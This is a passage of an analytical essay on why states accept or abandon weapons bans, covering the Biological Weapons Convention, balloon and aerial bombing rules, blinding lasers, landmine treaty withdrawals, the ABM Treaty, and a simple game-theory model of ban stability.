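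Kissinger's paper for the president offered a compromise that would have banned toxins from living organisms but permitted artificial ones. Nixon renounced both in February 1970. Meselson says Kissinger told him that a passage in Meselson's own paper on toxins had decided the matter. In it, Meselson argued that the president would lose credibility if he gave up germs but kept the poisons they produce. By this account, Nixon cared about his reputation, but he also thought he was giving up very little.

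In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The agency had earlier stockpiled such materials for assassinations. The Pentagon's arguments about slow retaliation and nuclear weapons did not apply to that use.

### Why a strong state might ban a powerful weapon

Meselson had a different argument against biological weapons, which applied even if they were effective. On a visit to Fort Detrick in 1963, he asked why the army wanted them, and a colonel replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason for the United States to stop. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked in the Statecraft interview. The United States already had the most expensive means of mass killing, which few countries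 could afford to copy, and a cheap substitute would give many other governments the same power.

Meselson made part of this case to the senators in 1969. He said a biological attack on a nuclear power would be "absolutely lunatic" because it would leave the victim's missiles undamaged and ready to fire. But he said biological weapons had certain advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons. Senator Clifford Case asked whether such a country could use them to deter an attack, and Meselson agreed that it could.

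The argument also explains why the United States might stop its own research before anybody else agreed to a treaty. Biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear ones but still expensive to develop. Meselson says in PBS's *Plague War* that the American programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff. Other countries could copy the results much more easily than they could have produced them alone. The United States was therefore paying to develop a weapon that would help its enemies more than itself.

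This suggests that the marginality thesis needs refining, because a strong state may want to ban a powerful weapon that would reduce its advantage over weaker states. The weapon's effectiveness is then a reason to ban it. Earl St Vincent reasoned the same way in 1804 when he opposed British support for underwater attack. The refined thesis is still realist, because it explains the ban by the interests of strong states, but it contradicts the claim that only ineffective weapons get banned.

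It is less certain that the argument persuaded Nixon. Tucker thinks it plausible that American planners feared cheap biological weapons in the hands of hostile poorer countries. He thinks Nixon's renunciation misleadingly told other countries that biological weapons had little military use and were not worth the effort. But American officials said much the same to one another in secret. Their October summary did not list the spread of biological weapons to poorer states among the reasons for giving them up. The officials wrote that almost any industrial country could produce the weapons, but that no country was known to consider them important to its security.

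Meselson's papers reached Kissinger, and the argument may have influenced people without appearing in the summary. However, the clearest statements that it was part of the official reasoning come from Meselson himself, decades later. The documents from 1969 better support the simpler explanation that the United States did not need the weapons.

### Britain's treaty and the lack of inspections

Britain proposed the convention in the summer of 1969, before Nixon's decision, when it presented a draft treaty on biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons and did not accept a separate biological treaty until 1971. British diplomats thought biological weapons would be easier to ban on their own, because armies had used gas widely and many still valued it. They chose the weapon that states would find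 easier to give up, as the marginality thesis predicts.

The refinement also fits Britain, which had nuclear weapons and would have lost some of its advantage if poorer states had acquired cheap means of mass killing. But Britain had abandoned its offensive biological programme in the 1950s, so it gave up little by proposing the ban. According to Meselson, it also wanted to classify toxins as chemical weapons so that it could keep them. Britain therefore seems to have been protecting something it might still use more than trying to prevent all access to cheap weapons. The final treaty covered toxins however they were made.

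The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused may hold a veto there. This weak enforcement is easy to explain if biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, because the United States would then lose little if a rival cheated. The United States had already decided to destroy its own stocks, so joining the treaty required it to give up almost nothing more.

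The lack of inspections is harder to reconcile with a plan to keep the weapons from weaker states, since such a plan depends on other countries complying. The treaty lacked inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors in 1972. A treaty without inspections may have been the only one possible, and it still gave governments a rule to cite against anyone who built the weapons.

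That excuse no longer held by 2001, when negotiators in Geneva had drafted an agreement on declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States, by then the strongest military power and openly worried about biological weapons in the hands of hostile states, rejected the draft that July. The George W. Bush administration doubted the measures would catch cheats and feared they would expose defensive research and business secrets. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association for much of the business opposition, and recalls that the head of one large drug company told him he would welcome inspections.

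If the draft would have caught few cheats, the United States could have rejected it and still wanted an effective ban. But a government that mainly wanted to deny the weapon to weaker states might have been expected to propose something stronger. The United States put more weight on protecting its own laboratories and companies than on denying weaker states a cheap weapon.

### The Soviet programme

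The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Malet (2012) puts the programme's peak staff at 60,000, about twenty times the American programme's staff in 1969. Soviet leaders already had thousands of nuclear warheads, but they were evidently not persuaded that these made biological weapons redundant. Fidler (2004), in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, uses the contrast to show that two nuclear superpowers could come to opposite conclusions about the same weapon at the same time.

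This undermines the claim that the convention banned what nobody wanted, but the size of the programme does not prove that Soviet generals had found a good use for the weapons. According to former programme officials, Moscow believed that Nixon's renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret American programme. It also knew that the United States led in molecular biology. One large Soviet factory, built in the early 1980s, was a standby plant that carried out test runs but, according to its former deputy director, never produced a stockpile. Some of the Soviet spending was therefore a precaution against an American programme that did not exist.

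The Soviet Union valued biological weapons and broke the ban. The United States obeyed it, apart from the CIA's hidden stock, but most of its government had already decided it did not need the weapons. Neither country clearly kept to the ban while wanting the weapons, so neither passes the three-part test. Iraq followed the Soviet pattern on a smaller scale, signing the convention in 1972 and running a secret programme from 1974.

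Other governments learned the full extent of the Soviet programme only between 1989 and 1992, at least fourteen years after the convention took effect. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk had released disease spores and killed dozens of people nearby, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. In 1998 the Russian general in charge of biological defence admitted that work at one test site had directly violated the convention.

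### Critics of the taboo

In *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, McCauley and Payne (2010) argue that governments are relying on the wrong kind of restraint. They start from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 argument that arms control should serve the same purposes as military strategy and limit the weapons most likely to provoke a war, because a state can observe its rivals' weapons better than their intentions.

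According to McCauley and Payne, governments have strengthened the taboo on using biological weapons, but their efforts to limit the ability to make them have stalled. A state can keep a suspicious laboratory and call it defensive, and its rivals may assume it is developing weapons. This is especially dangerous if a powerful country believes in attacking such programmes before they mature, as the Bush administration did. A taboo among governments also does little to restrain terrorists.

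Their criticism also applies to how much states gave up. The convention bans possession but allows work on dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes, and Nixon's order permitted any offensive research that defence required. A state that keeps this knowledge could return to the weapons more quickly than one that never had them. Still, the United States destroyed its stocks and dismantled or converted its factories, which was more than the Geneva Protocol had required of any state.

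### The convention in 2026 and the effect of AI

The convention has almost 190 members but still has no inspectors. In 2022 the members set up a working group to discuss ways of checking compliance, but the group had not agreed on an inspection system by the end of 2025. The US government has said in recent annual reports that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive programmes, which both deny. Egypt has signed the convention but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed.

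Long before modern AI, some officers expected biotechnology to make biological weapons more attractive. In 1989 the American naval officer Steven Rose wrote that designers had "only just begun to explore" biotechnology's military potential, and his article won awards from the Joint Chiefs and the Naval War College. Meselson, who quotes the article, replied that people have very rarely used disease as a weapon, although the technology has existed for decades. He thought the choices of the major powers would decide whether its use stayed rare.

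AI has so far changed the debate mainly by raising fears that more people could make biological weapons. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make them. That September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI. Both responses fit Meselson's argument, because a weapon that becomes easier to make threatens the strongest states more.

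No government has publicly argued that AI makes biological weapons worth having. In 1969, US officials objected that the weapons were slow, unreliable and hard to control, and making them cheaper removes none of those faults. But if AI helped scientists predict and limit a weapon's effects, it would weaken one of the main military reasons the United States had for giving up biological weapons.

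## Aerial bombing, blinding lasers and landmines: when a weapon's value changes

American officials who judged biological weapons in 1969 could draw on years of secret trials, but delegates who ban a weapon before any army has used it know much less. A blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) applies an argument from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, governments could still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become difficult.

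Governments also don't know how useful a new weapon will be. The marginality thesis covers whether states keep bans as well as whether they accept them, so it predicts that a ban made in ignorance will fail if the weapon turns out to be useful and last if it doesn't. Bombing from the air became far more valuable after states first banned it. The military value of blinding lasers was never tested. Anti-personnel mines seemed to be losing their value when most of Europe gave them up, and regained it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

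### The balloon ban

Russia put bombing from balloons on the programme of the 1899 Hague conference. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands said such attacks resembled treachery because nobody could guard against them. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia thought armies already had enough ways to injure an enemy. A subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

A week later Captain Crozier, the American delegate, who had voted for the ban, asked to limit it to five years. He said that the balloon of 1899 could not be steered, carried little, and would scatter its explosives over soldiers and civilians. A better one, he argued, might decide a battle at its critical moment and so shorten the war. Gilinsky sought a ten-year limit but failed, and the conference unanimously adopted Crozier's, which in effect banned the weapon only while it had little military value.

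They gave up little even for those five years. The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". It applied only in wars between its parties, as did the Hague declarations on gas and expanding bullets, and Britain did not ratify it. Lord Wolseley, who commanded the British army, wanted to explore bombing from balloons because better weapons could make up for small numbers.

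The ban expired in September 1905, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. By the second Hague conference in 1907, airships could be steered. Delegates heard reports of a German airship that flew at thirty miles an hour and of a French army airship, *La Patrie*, that had carried the prime minister around Paris for two hours. Belgium proposed another five-year ban, and Britain successfully moved to extend it until the end of a third peace conference. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with seven abstentions, but France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained because it would have to keep studying air warfare anyway if the other great powers did.

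Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. The third conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force (lagen.nu), though every air force ignores it.

Britain had changed its mind because it now feared that aircraft would weaken the protection its navy gave it. France and Germany led in airships and expected to gain from them. Britain wanted a ban because it expected aircraft to work, which does not fit Royse's formula well. But the countries that hoped to benefit from aircraft refused to accept a ban, which made it worthless. The basic thesis explains that failure, although support for the ban depended on each state's relative advantage.

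### Rules for bombers

An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane near Tripoli in 1911. During the First World War, German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians. These were small numbers for that war, but the raids led many people to believe that the next war would be fought largely over cities.

Jurists from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 and drafted rules of air warfare. According to lagen.nu, no state ever adopted them in binding form. The main provision, Article 24, is reproduced in a 1934 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. It allowed bombing only of military objectives, such as troops, depots, arms factories and military transport lines. Away from the land fighting, aircraft could not bomb towns, and they could not attack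 a military target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could bomb a town if they had good reason to think enough troops were there to justify the danger to civilians.

The draft left air forces free to own bombers and to use them against anything of direct military importance. Even so, a British air minister told the Commons in April 1930 that the powers could not agree on the rules, so Britain had taken no steps to ratify them (Hansard (1930)). The naval article suggests why officers disliked the rules. A gunner could shell targets anywhere within range, even though his shells would also land on civilians, while an airman attacking the same target had to hold back. The article called for one standard for all bombardment, and argued that rules preventing the effective use of weapons against legitimate targets were "foredoomed to disobedience in wartime".

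### The disarmament conference

Governments tried again at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932. US President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers. One objection was that a country could turn its airliners into bombers, so abolition might favour whichever country had the most civil aircraft.

In July 1932 Britain proposed to ban all bombing outside limits to be set by a convention, ban all attacks on civilians, and cap the weight and number of military aircraft. In the same statement, printed in Hansard (1932), Britain pointed out that it relied on aircraft more than any other power to "police and control undeveloped regions". The Royal Air Force bombed rebellious villages in places such as Iraq, which cost much less than sending troops.

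Britain offered to give up bombing in Europe, where it feared being a victim, but its plan made an exception for police bombing in outlying regions, where only its own aircraft flew. The exception drew strong criticism when the plan passed its first reading in May 1933, according to the Press Association's *Aerial Bombing*. Some critics sarcastically suggested that governments should keep police bombing for citizens within their own frontiers. In the Commons a month later, Captain Harold Balfour asked the government to keep the exception, arguing that aircraft were the "sole economical means" of meeting Britain's obligations in certain territories and that ground fighting would cause more casualties (Hansard (1933)).

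Fear of the bomber was by then intense. In *The Air Threat*, a speech he gave as a senior minister in November 1932, Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". Such fear made a ban popular but also made it dangerous to be the one country that obeyed. In the spring of 1934 Arthur Henderson, the president of the conference, took a new plan to the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. It allowed police bombing on remote frontiers and the bombing of submarines. *Time* reported that Barthou, whose country had submarines, as well as bombers that could reach Berlin or Rome in under four hours, was not impressed.

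The talks failed partly because bombers were useful, but Germany had also walked out in October 1933 and was secretly building an air force. A ban on bombing could hardly have survived the wider collapse of disarmament.

### The bombing of cities

When war began in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany promised to spare civilians from air attack. Germany bombed Warsaw that same month and Rotterdam the following May. Britain at first tried to hit factories and railways in Germany, but its bombers flew at night to survive and could rarely find them. An official study in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the government made the morale of German industrial workers the main objective, which meant bombing the districts where they lived. American aircraft burned much of Tokyo on the night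 of 9 March 1945 and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

In 1899 Crozier thought that a weapon too inaccurate to hit soldiers without also hitting civilians was suitable for a ban. British bombers had the same fault in 1942, but Britain used them on whole cities because it then had no other way to strike Germany itself. Historians still argue about how much this achieved, and German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. But the thesis is about what governments believed, and they believed in bombing enough to devote a large part of their war effort to it.

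Aerial bombing is the strongest evidence for the claim that states ban only militarily marginal weapons. States accepted a ban when the weapon was useless, let it lapse when the weapon improved, and refused or ignored every later restriction that would have made a difference. They had never made a treaty on bombers that bound them all, so they did not have to break one.

The Additional Protocol of 1977 forbade attackers to treat separate military targets in a city as a single target, which rules out much of the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. By then American aircraft in Vietnam had used laser-guided bombs that could hit a single bridge, so a well-equipped air force no longer needed to destroy a district to hit a factory. Britain and the United States also insisted that the protocol's new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, the only city-destroying weapons they still considered vital.

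### Lasers that blind

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A few had also built lasers to attack eyesight or the instruments that soldiers look through. Britain sent a device for dazzling low-flying pilots to the Falklands in 1982 but did not use it. The US Army mounted a laser called Stingray on an armoured vehicle to find and disable enemy sights. It took two prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them either. The Army's Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on a rifle, had the same official purpose but could also blind people. In 1995 a Chinese state company advertised a portable laser, the ZM-87, which it said could injure eyes from two to three kilometres away.

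Blinding lasers had military attractions. A laser beam is silent and arrives instantly, so a soldier need not allow for wind or the target's movement. It could disable a pilot or a tank gunner, and might make others afraid to use their sights. But for most purposes a bullet is more dependable. Smoke, fog and rain weaken a beam, and it cannot reach anyone behind cover. Goggles can filter out a known wavelength, although they help less against a laser that can change its wavelength. The user may also be unable to tell whether the target has been blinded.

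Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when most governments still considered the idea science fiction. Campaigners had no laser victims to point to, so a 1994 pamphlet from the Red Cross committee compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. It also argued that blindness from a laser is permanent, untreatable and harder to bear than most wounds. American military lawyers had replied to this kind of argument in 1988, reasoning that if a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy, the law can hardly forbid him to blind that enemy instead. Supporters of a ban answered that most of the wounded recover, whereas a weapon designed to blind would leave thousands of young people disabled for life.

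The United States opposed a ban at first, partly because it feared losing its rangefinders and guided bombs. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes, and members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to stop them. Defense Secretary William Perry announced in September that American forces would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that the United States would support a treaty. The army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

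Self-interest, like public pressure, favoured a ban. American forces depended on pilots and optical sights more than any likely enemy did, and the Chinese advertisement showed that others could sell a blinding laser to anyone. Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that states seldom restrict weapons they do not yet have, because secrecy hides how fast their rivals are catching up. In his account, restriction appeals only to a leading state that is unusually far-sighted and expects to lose its lead soon. He developed the argument from weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, but it fits the American decision of 1995 well. It is hard to tell how much this reasoning mattered compared with pressure from campaigners, because both became strong in the same year.

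### What the laser protocol left legal

States adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, adding it to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. It prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The blindness must be irreversible and seriously disabling, with eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes. The protocol also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, but not making or keeping them.

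Armies can still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and attack optical equipment. The treaty does not cover blindness that results incidentally from a lawful use, such as when an observer loses his sight because a laser strikes the binoculars he is looking through. American troops later used dazzling lasers at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers, and several countries have developed much more powerful lasers that burn through drones.

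States therefore gave up the least useful kind of laser and kept those they wanted most, which helps explain why the ban was easy to join. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties in July 2024, including the United States, Russia and China.

The American cancellation counts slightly against the thesis. The rifle-mounted laser was officially a weapon against optical equipment, so the United States might have kept it under the treaty's exception. The army had wanted it enough to prepare for production, and gave it up at least partly because people found it repugnant. But nobody had shown that it would be worth much in battle, and soldiers had other ways of dealing with an enemy observer. In the three-part test, the blinding laser scores weakly on military value and hardly at all on temptation, because no party to the protocol has fought a war in which blinding people would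 clearly have helped it.

The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by comparing the agreements under the 1980 convention. It finds that early, precise bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, influenced what states developed, while late restrictions on weapons already in their arsenals were slow and easily reversed. Watts likewise lists novelty and deployment, as well as effectiveness, among the qualities that affect whether states will regulate a weapon. Timing probably matters, since nobody had built stockpiles, trained units or planned campaigns around blinding lasers. But the balloon ban was even earlier and failed within a decade. A better explanation for the difference is that airships and aeroplanes became valuable and blinding lasers did not.

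### What a failed ban can leave behind

Some scholars of the laws of war think this way of judging early bans is short-sighted. In their view, each agreement provides wording, precedents and comparisons for the next, so a ban that fails in one war may still influence the law decades later. Governments seldom stop regulating a weapon once they have started.

Bullets are their clearest example. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 treated the ban on expanding bullets as a continuation of the 1868 declaration on exploding ones, and the British government found it hard to deny that the Dum-Dum violated the spirit of that declaration. Some states backed the 1899 ban partly to weaken Britain, but later governments took the rule seriously.

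The 1907 conference added the words "by whatever means" to the rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that it covered aircraft. When French aircraft made their first large raid on German factories in 1915, France justified it by saying that the factories made poison gas, which suggests that it felt some need for an excuse. The League of Nations cited the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court relied on the same rules in considering whether the atomic bombings were lawful.

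This is good evidence that early bans can influence later law, but much weaker evidence that they influence armies. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians even though the draft rules of 1923 already existed. After the Second World War, states might have written the protections of 1977 without those rules. The argument does correct the tendency of the marginality thesis's defenders to judge a ban only by its first war. Governments can return to an old rule if the weapon's value later falls.

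### How useful are landmines?

Anti-personnel mines were old and common when states banned them. A victim sets one off by stepping on it or touching a wire. Armies use them to slow attacking infantry, steer them towards the defenders' guns, and stop enemy engineers from removing anti-vehicle mines. The 1980 convention restricted these uses, and a stricter 1996 version added rules on marking and monitoring minefields. Because the convention's members work by consensus, they could not agree on a complete ban. A group of governments and campaigners then negotiated one separately, and states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

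The Ottawa treaty, which took effect in 1999, bans the possession and use of anti-personnel mines and gives members four years to destroy their stocks. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or charges that a soldier sets off by remote command, so an army keeps much of what it needs to defend ground.

The Red Cross committee published the best-known study of the mines' military value in 1996. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found hardly any in which anti-personnel mines had affected the outcome. Minefields worked only while troops watched them and covered them with fire, and they often injured the army that had laid them. US forces scattered about 118,000 mines of all kinds in the 1991 Gulf War, but in 2002 the Pentagon could give congressional auditors no evidence that these had caused any Iraqi casualties.

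However, the Red Cross committee was campaigning for a ban, and Blagden's standard was demanding. Few weapons determine the outcome of a war on their own, and a mine that costs a few dollars is worth laying if it delays an attack by an hour. The Gulf War is also a poor guide for countries that expect to defend their own territory against a larger army.

States that expected to fight that kind of war mostly stayed out. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined. The United States wanted exceptions for the Korean border and for mines that protect its anti-tank mines, and refused to sign when it did not get them. Finland, which has a small army and a border of some 1,340 kilometres with Russia, also had military reasons to delay. It joined in 2012, after setting aside money for other weapons, and destroyed more than a million mines. Finland is one of the better counterexamples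 to the absolute version of the thesis, because it gave up a weapon that its own officers valued while its most likely enemy kept it.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how states judged the military value of anti-personnel mines. In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields covered by drones, helicopters and artillery did much to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, accounted for much of this effect, but anti-personnel mines made it more dangerous for Ukrainian engineers to clear a path on foot.

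On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. Members must give six months' notice, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Lieber Institute sees the withdrawals as a sign that a ban becomes fragile once governments think a weapon useful and include it in their defence plans.

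The five governments did not all want mines equally. Estonia's defence minister said that his country had no immediate plans to acquire any, while officials in Lithuania and Finland talked of producing them. Estonia left partly to send Russia a signal and partly as insurance. Even so, the withdrawals strongly support the claim that states *keep* a ban only while the weapon offers them little. Finland had been a counterexample, but it kept the ban for thirteen years of peace and withdrew when its government began to take the possibility of invasion more seriously.

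Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions. These are bombs or shells that release many small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets do not explode on landing and kill civilians later. Lithuania's withdrawal, the first by any member, took effect on 6 March 2025. Its government argued that it could not risk giving up an effective weapon that Russia was using freely. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

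Ukraine was never a party to the cluster munitions treaty, and the United States began sending it cluster shells in July 2023. President Joe Biden explained that Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery ammunition. The cluster shells' value over replacement had risen because the permitted alternative had become scarce, not because the shells had improved. Uppsala University (2026) credits the treaty with doing real damage to the reputations of countries that use cluster munitions. Several of America's allies did object to the deliveries, but Washington could evidently tolerate the damage to its reputation.

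Ukraine already belonged to the Ottawa treaty when Russia invaded. Human Rights Watch accused Ukrainian forces of scattering banned mines around Izium in 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines whose batteries run down after a set time. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the treaty in June 2025. But a member that is at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends, so withdrawal could not free Ukraine from the ban during the war. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members objected.

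The treaty's drafters foresaw this temptation and included a clause meant to stop states from escaping their obligations. Ukraine's decision suggests that a government that thinks its survival is at stake will not be restrained by such a clause, as Royse would have predicted. Yet Ukraine still tried to give its actions a legal form, even though Russia, which was not bound by the treaty, was laying mines on an enormous scale.

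### Why most members stayed

About 160 states remain in the Ottawa treaty. Most of them give up little by staying, because they do not expect a large army to invade. Many, such as Cambodia and Angola, know mines mainly as a danger that kills farmers, and membership helps them get money and experts for clearance. Such a government would lose more than it gained by leaving. The thesis easily explains why these states stay, but not why so many of them worked for a ban instead of simply not buying mines.

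The ban may also have affected countries that did not join it. The United States laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the Gulf War, although no treaty prohibited this. But it also had little reason to lay them, since its forces were usually attacking or patrolling rather than holding a fixed line, so the effect of the stigma is hard to separate from the lack of need.

Norway also borders Russia, but it decided in 2025 to stay in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the stigma against mines would make it easier for others to use them again. Norway accepted some military disadvantage to keep the ban, but less than Finland would have, because its border with Russia is under 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, well away from most of its people.

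## Limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences

Finland gave up anti-personnel mines while Russia kept them, but during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union restricted the same weapons at the same time. In 1972 the two rivals limited their defences against nuclear missiles, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Senior officers had wanted these weapons, so the treaties are harder to reconcile with the marginality thesis than the ban on blinding lasers is.

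### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to install interceptors (missiles that could destroy incoming nuclear warheads) around Moscow. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously recommended a national missile defence in 1966. President Nixon's plan for up to twelve missile defence sites survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie.

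Opponents argued that missile defences would cost both countries a great deal and make neither safer. Each country deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. If one side built a defence, the other would fear that its surviving missiles could no longer get through, and would add warheads until they could. The first side would then need a larger defence and more warheads of its own.

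Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May. It let each side defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The two governments also promised not to develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other equipment rather than with inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the equipment the other side used.

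The strategist Lawrence Freedman gives a realist explanation in *Whatever Happened to Arms Control?*. By 1972, he writes, both sides knew that decoys and multiple warheads could easily overwhelm a defence, so they lost little by giving up "expensive and useless systems". The United States completed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months, which supports his explanation.

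However, the ineffectiveness of missile defence does not by itself explain why the two governments wanted a treaty, since a government certain that it would never work could have let its rival waste money on it. Each had to allow for the chance that the other's defence would work, or would improve, and building extra missiles as a precaution was expensive. They also banned space-based interceptors, which nobody could yet build. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once, including disarmament, a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union.

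Compliance was good but not perfect. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, so they would be of little use in guiding interceptors. The Soviet Union built one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. President Ronald Reagan wanted a space-based defence from 1983, but Congress would not pay for tests that violated the treaty as it was usually interpreted. The United States had no working system to deploy, so it gave up less by obeying the treaty than Reagan's ambitions suggest.

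The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted to defend against a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea, a much easier task than stopping a Soviet attack. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Work on a test site in Alaska began a few days later, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive. The treaty had lasted thirty years, but it ended when one party came to value what it prohibited, as the thesis predicts.

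### A model of a mutual ban

A small invented model shows why a weapon's usefulness need not prevent a ban. Suppose two equally strong states could each acquire a new weapon. In every period, a state's gain or loss depends on which of them has it:

| | Rival lacks the weapon | Rival has the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| State lacks the weapon | 0 | Loses more than c |
| State has the weapon | Gains g | Loses c |

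In any one period, each state does better by having the weapon, whatever its rival does. But if both have it, each loses c per period, because it pays for its own weapon and faces the other's. Under a ban both get 0, so the ban is worth c per period to each state, however large the gain g is, and g affects only how strongly each is tempted to cheat.

Whether the ban lasts depends on the detection lag. Suppose a state cheats and gains g for T periods, its rival then discovers the breach, and both keep the weapon for good. Governments care less about the distant future, so we multiply the value of each period by d, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. The cheat gains a total of g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) before discovery and loses c·d^T/(1 − d) afterwards. Cheating does not pay, and the ban holds, when

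g(1 − d^T) ≤ c·d^T

Let c be 4 and d be 0.8. If the rival discovers a breach after one period, the ban survives a temptation of up to 16, four times what it saves each state. The limit falls to 4.2 if discovery takes three periods and to 1.9 if it takes five. A ban on a very useful weapon can therefore last if states find breaches quickly, while slow discovery can end a ban on a much less useful one.

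A more powerful weapon usually increases g, but it may also increase c by making an arms race more expensive or more dangerous. If both double, the condition for a lasting ban stays the same. Opponents of missile defence made roughly this argument, since they thought an effective system would also provoke the most dangerous response.

The model leaves out some serious obstacles. A state that would gain even if both sides had the weapon, like the poor neighbour in the burrower example, has no reason to accept a ban. The punishment also comes too late if a head start of T periods is enough to win a war. And two states that already have the weapon may stay armed, because neither gains by giving it up alone. The model shows that a ban on a useful weapon is possible, which counters the absolute version of the thesis in principle, but not that such bans are likely.

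### When inspection reveals too much

If quick discovery can protect a ban even when the temptation to cheat is large, states should be able to agree to limit almost any weapon by admitting enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach this conclusion with a more general model and then explain why such agreements are rare. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. If monitoring had no side effects, some imperfect level of it would always be enough to support an agreement, even if the weapon could change the balance of power quickly and decisively.

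The apparent conflict with the simpler model's limit of 16 arises only because that model always gives a cheat a full period's head start. If cheating were discovered within a quarter of a period, the ban would survive a temptation of about 70.

An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also sees its layout, other weapons and weak points, and the inspector's government could use that knowledge in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

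Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, which the United States took as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein had another reason to obstruct them, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and its intelligence service had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that guarded him. That office was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

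The theory also helps explain why the naval powers agreed on battleships after the First World War but not on aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories. The British navy's leaders opposed inspections partly because inspectors would see how small Britain's stocks of war material had become, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

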